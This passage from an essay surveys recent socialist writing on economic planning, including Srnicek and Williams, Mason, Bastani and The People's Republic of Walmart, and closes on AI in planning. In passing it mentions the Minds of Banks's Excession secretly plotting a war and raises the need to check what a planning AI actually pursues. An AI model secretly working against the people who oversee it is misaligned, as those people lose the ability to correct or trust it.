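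The manifesto calls for post-capitalist planning, with collective control over central authority, but doesn't explain how people would overrule "The Plan". Williams and Srnicek want to define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by votes and assemblies, and they say that secrecy sometimes has its place. Under this definition, a planner could ignore every vote and still claim to be democratic, as could the Minds that secretly plotted a war in *Excession*.

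Two years later, Srnicek and Williams (2015) did cite *Red Plenty*, in an endnote to *Inventing the Future*. They argue that flexible manufacturing and fast deliveries would let a planned economy respond to changes in what people want. Without these technologies, they write, it might repeat the Soviet Union's economic problems, and in the note they recommend Spufford's "compelling quasi-fictional account" of those problems. So they use the novel as a warning mainly about inflexible production, which new technology might fix. They cite Dyer-Witheford's essay in three more notes, on using the latest computing for postcapitalist ends, on software agents, and on the growth in computing speed. The book's index lists neither Banks nor Bogdanov.

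Srnicek and Williams also think the purpose of utopian fiction is to teach people what to want and widen their sense of what is possible. Their example is the Russian enthusiasm for space travel, which was so strong that a rumoured flight to the moon nearly caused a riot in 1924. They say that the early dreamers went on to influence rocket science. Mark Fisher takes a similar view in his foreword to *Economic Science Fictions*, a collection edited by Davies, where he calls such stories "effective virtualities". However, the space travel example may overstate the value of fiction about planning, because a plan, unlike a rocket that explodes in front of its engineers, can fail for years while every report describes it as a success.

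*Inventing the Future* contains a better answer to Mokhov than its endnote suggests. In the 1970s, workers facing redundancy at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace listed their skills and equipment, then wrote a plan of more than 1,200 pages for 150 useful products, including medical devices and heating for social housing. They had good reason to be honest because the list might save their jobs. They might have been less honest if a planner had used it to set next year's targets.

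Cybersyn offers similar evidence. When 40,000 truck owners went on strike in 1972, the government used the project's telex network to keep supplies moving. The factories wanted those supplies to arrive, so they had little reason to send false reports. A military coup ended the project the following year, before anyone could see what factories would report in quieter times. Srnicek and Williams themselves list the calculation problem among the questions the left still has to answer.

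### Mason, Bastani and the Walmart argument

According to Levy's *From The Russian Revolution To Socialism On Mars* (2016), Paul Mason begins the chapter of *Postcapitalism* (2015) on the transition from capitalism with an older novel, Bogdanov's *Red Star*, and the Trotskyist criticism of Stalin's planning. Levy thinks the answers Mason takes from them are too easy. Lucas, in *The Free Machine*, also counts Mises and Hayek, who opposed socialist planning, among the thinkers Mason draws on.

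*Red Star* depicts free clothes and a short working day, but it also contains an easily overlooked warning. In the novel, which Bogdanov published nine years before the Bolsheviks took power, a Martian named Sterni predicts that socialism will at first win in only a few countries on Earth, where years of siege, terror and militarism will deform it.

Mason wants to bring carbon emissions, necessary work and the cost of making an extra copy of a product as close to zero as possible. These goals can conflict, since machines that save labour may use more energy, and someone must decide how much each goal matters. To help correct mistakes, he proposes an open computer simulation of the economy that anyone could examine and improve. A simulation might have helped the Phools before they handed power to their machine, but a simulation of a real economy would still depend on what factories reported.

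Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) relies more on abundance. Bastani expects automation, solar power and asteroid mining to make most things cheap, and wants governments to provide free housing, transport, education and healthcare. Elections would be the main way to correct mistakes. The book's title resembles that of Damnjanović's article on the Culture, *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, but this doesn't show that Banks influenced Bastani, because the phrase was already a popular joke online.

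In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that companies such as Walmart already plan on the scale of a national economy, and that the public could own and control such planning. Mises would have replied that Walmart buys its goods from other companies, so it has market prices to plan with. A planner that also took over all the suppliers would have to calculate its own prices. According to *Current Affairs*, Phillips and Rozworski end the book by treating markets and planning as two ends of a spectrum, so a society could move towards planning gradually and see what works.

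### Hope without Mokhov

Some writers now use "red plenty" to mean the hope in Spufford's novel without its failure, as Robinson did in *The Ministry for the Future*. New Socialist's *Designing the future* uses it as the name of an era, and Dyer-Witheford ends his essay by looking forward to "a future red plenty".

One objection to the whole movement is that it inherited the abundance in these books but not their account of failure. The philosopher Tony Smith, whom Dyer-Witheford quotes, writes that the Soviet experience would be "completely irrelevant" to socialism if technology could supply nearly everything in unlimited amounts at almost no cost, though he doubts that this will happen soon. A film costs almost nothing to copy, but a washing machine still needs steel, and a planner has to decide who gets the steel. A reader commenting on the accelerationist manifesto pointed out that wherever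 something is scarce, "there is room for the exercise of power".

The objection applies less to Dyer-Witheford, because he worries about abundance too. He thinks putting a small automated factory in every home would speed up environmental destruction, and that a rich communist society might need planning more than ever to stay within ecological limits. Public Seminar's essay *Inventing the Future* (2015) criticizes Srnicek and Williams for never responding to ecological thinkers who doubt that such a future is possible.

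The reviewer in *Current Affairs* gives the most convincing reply, because he accepts what Mokhov says. He doesn't want socialism to wait for more honest managers, or for a "God-like" AI that doesn't need managers to fill in forms. In the meantime, he would keep prices and competition for consumer goods. Workers would own the companies, and public banks would finance them. The state would plan healthcare, education, energy, telecommunications and banking.

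Competition would help keep suppliers honest, though it would also preserve some of the market pressure that socialists dislike. He argues that planning can work in some industries, citing the fact that people in Britain and Canada live longer than Americans. Healthcare is only one reason for that, and British hospitals still buy many of their drugs and scanners from private companies. His godlike AI would have no managers with bad incentives, but it would raise a new problem, because people would have to find out what the AI itself wanted.

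"How to Make a Pencil", an essay from Logic Mag, proposes combining algorithms with protocols, or agreed procedures for making decisions, so that people's practical knowledge and values become part of planning. Workers who disliked a plan could then object before anyone had turned their wishes into a single objective function, though this would require people to attend meetings.

### Planning and the new AI

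The left can now use language models to write more of this fiction. *Other worlds* trained models on the words of Allende and of Stafford Beer, the British cyberneticist who led Cybersyn, and then interviewed the simulated men. It also used a model to write five-year plans for an alternate history running from 1973 to the present. Its stated aim was to inspire people, not to show that planned economies are viable, which is sensible because the plans were not tested in a real economy.

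By 2025 Dyer-Witheford was writing about who controls the technology. *A Spectre Haunts the Planet* (Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, 2025) rejects the techno-optimism of the investor Marc Andreessen. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni say they don't hate the internet, but detest its "capture, enclosure and transformation" by billionaires and financiers. Better AI makes the question of control more pressing. No clerk at Gosplan caught the viscose managers wrecking their machine, but a good model with access to the factory's sensors might have. Whoever controlled that model could watch every other workplace too. Public ownership would let voters choose the model's goal, but they would still need a way to check that the model was pursuing it.
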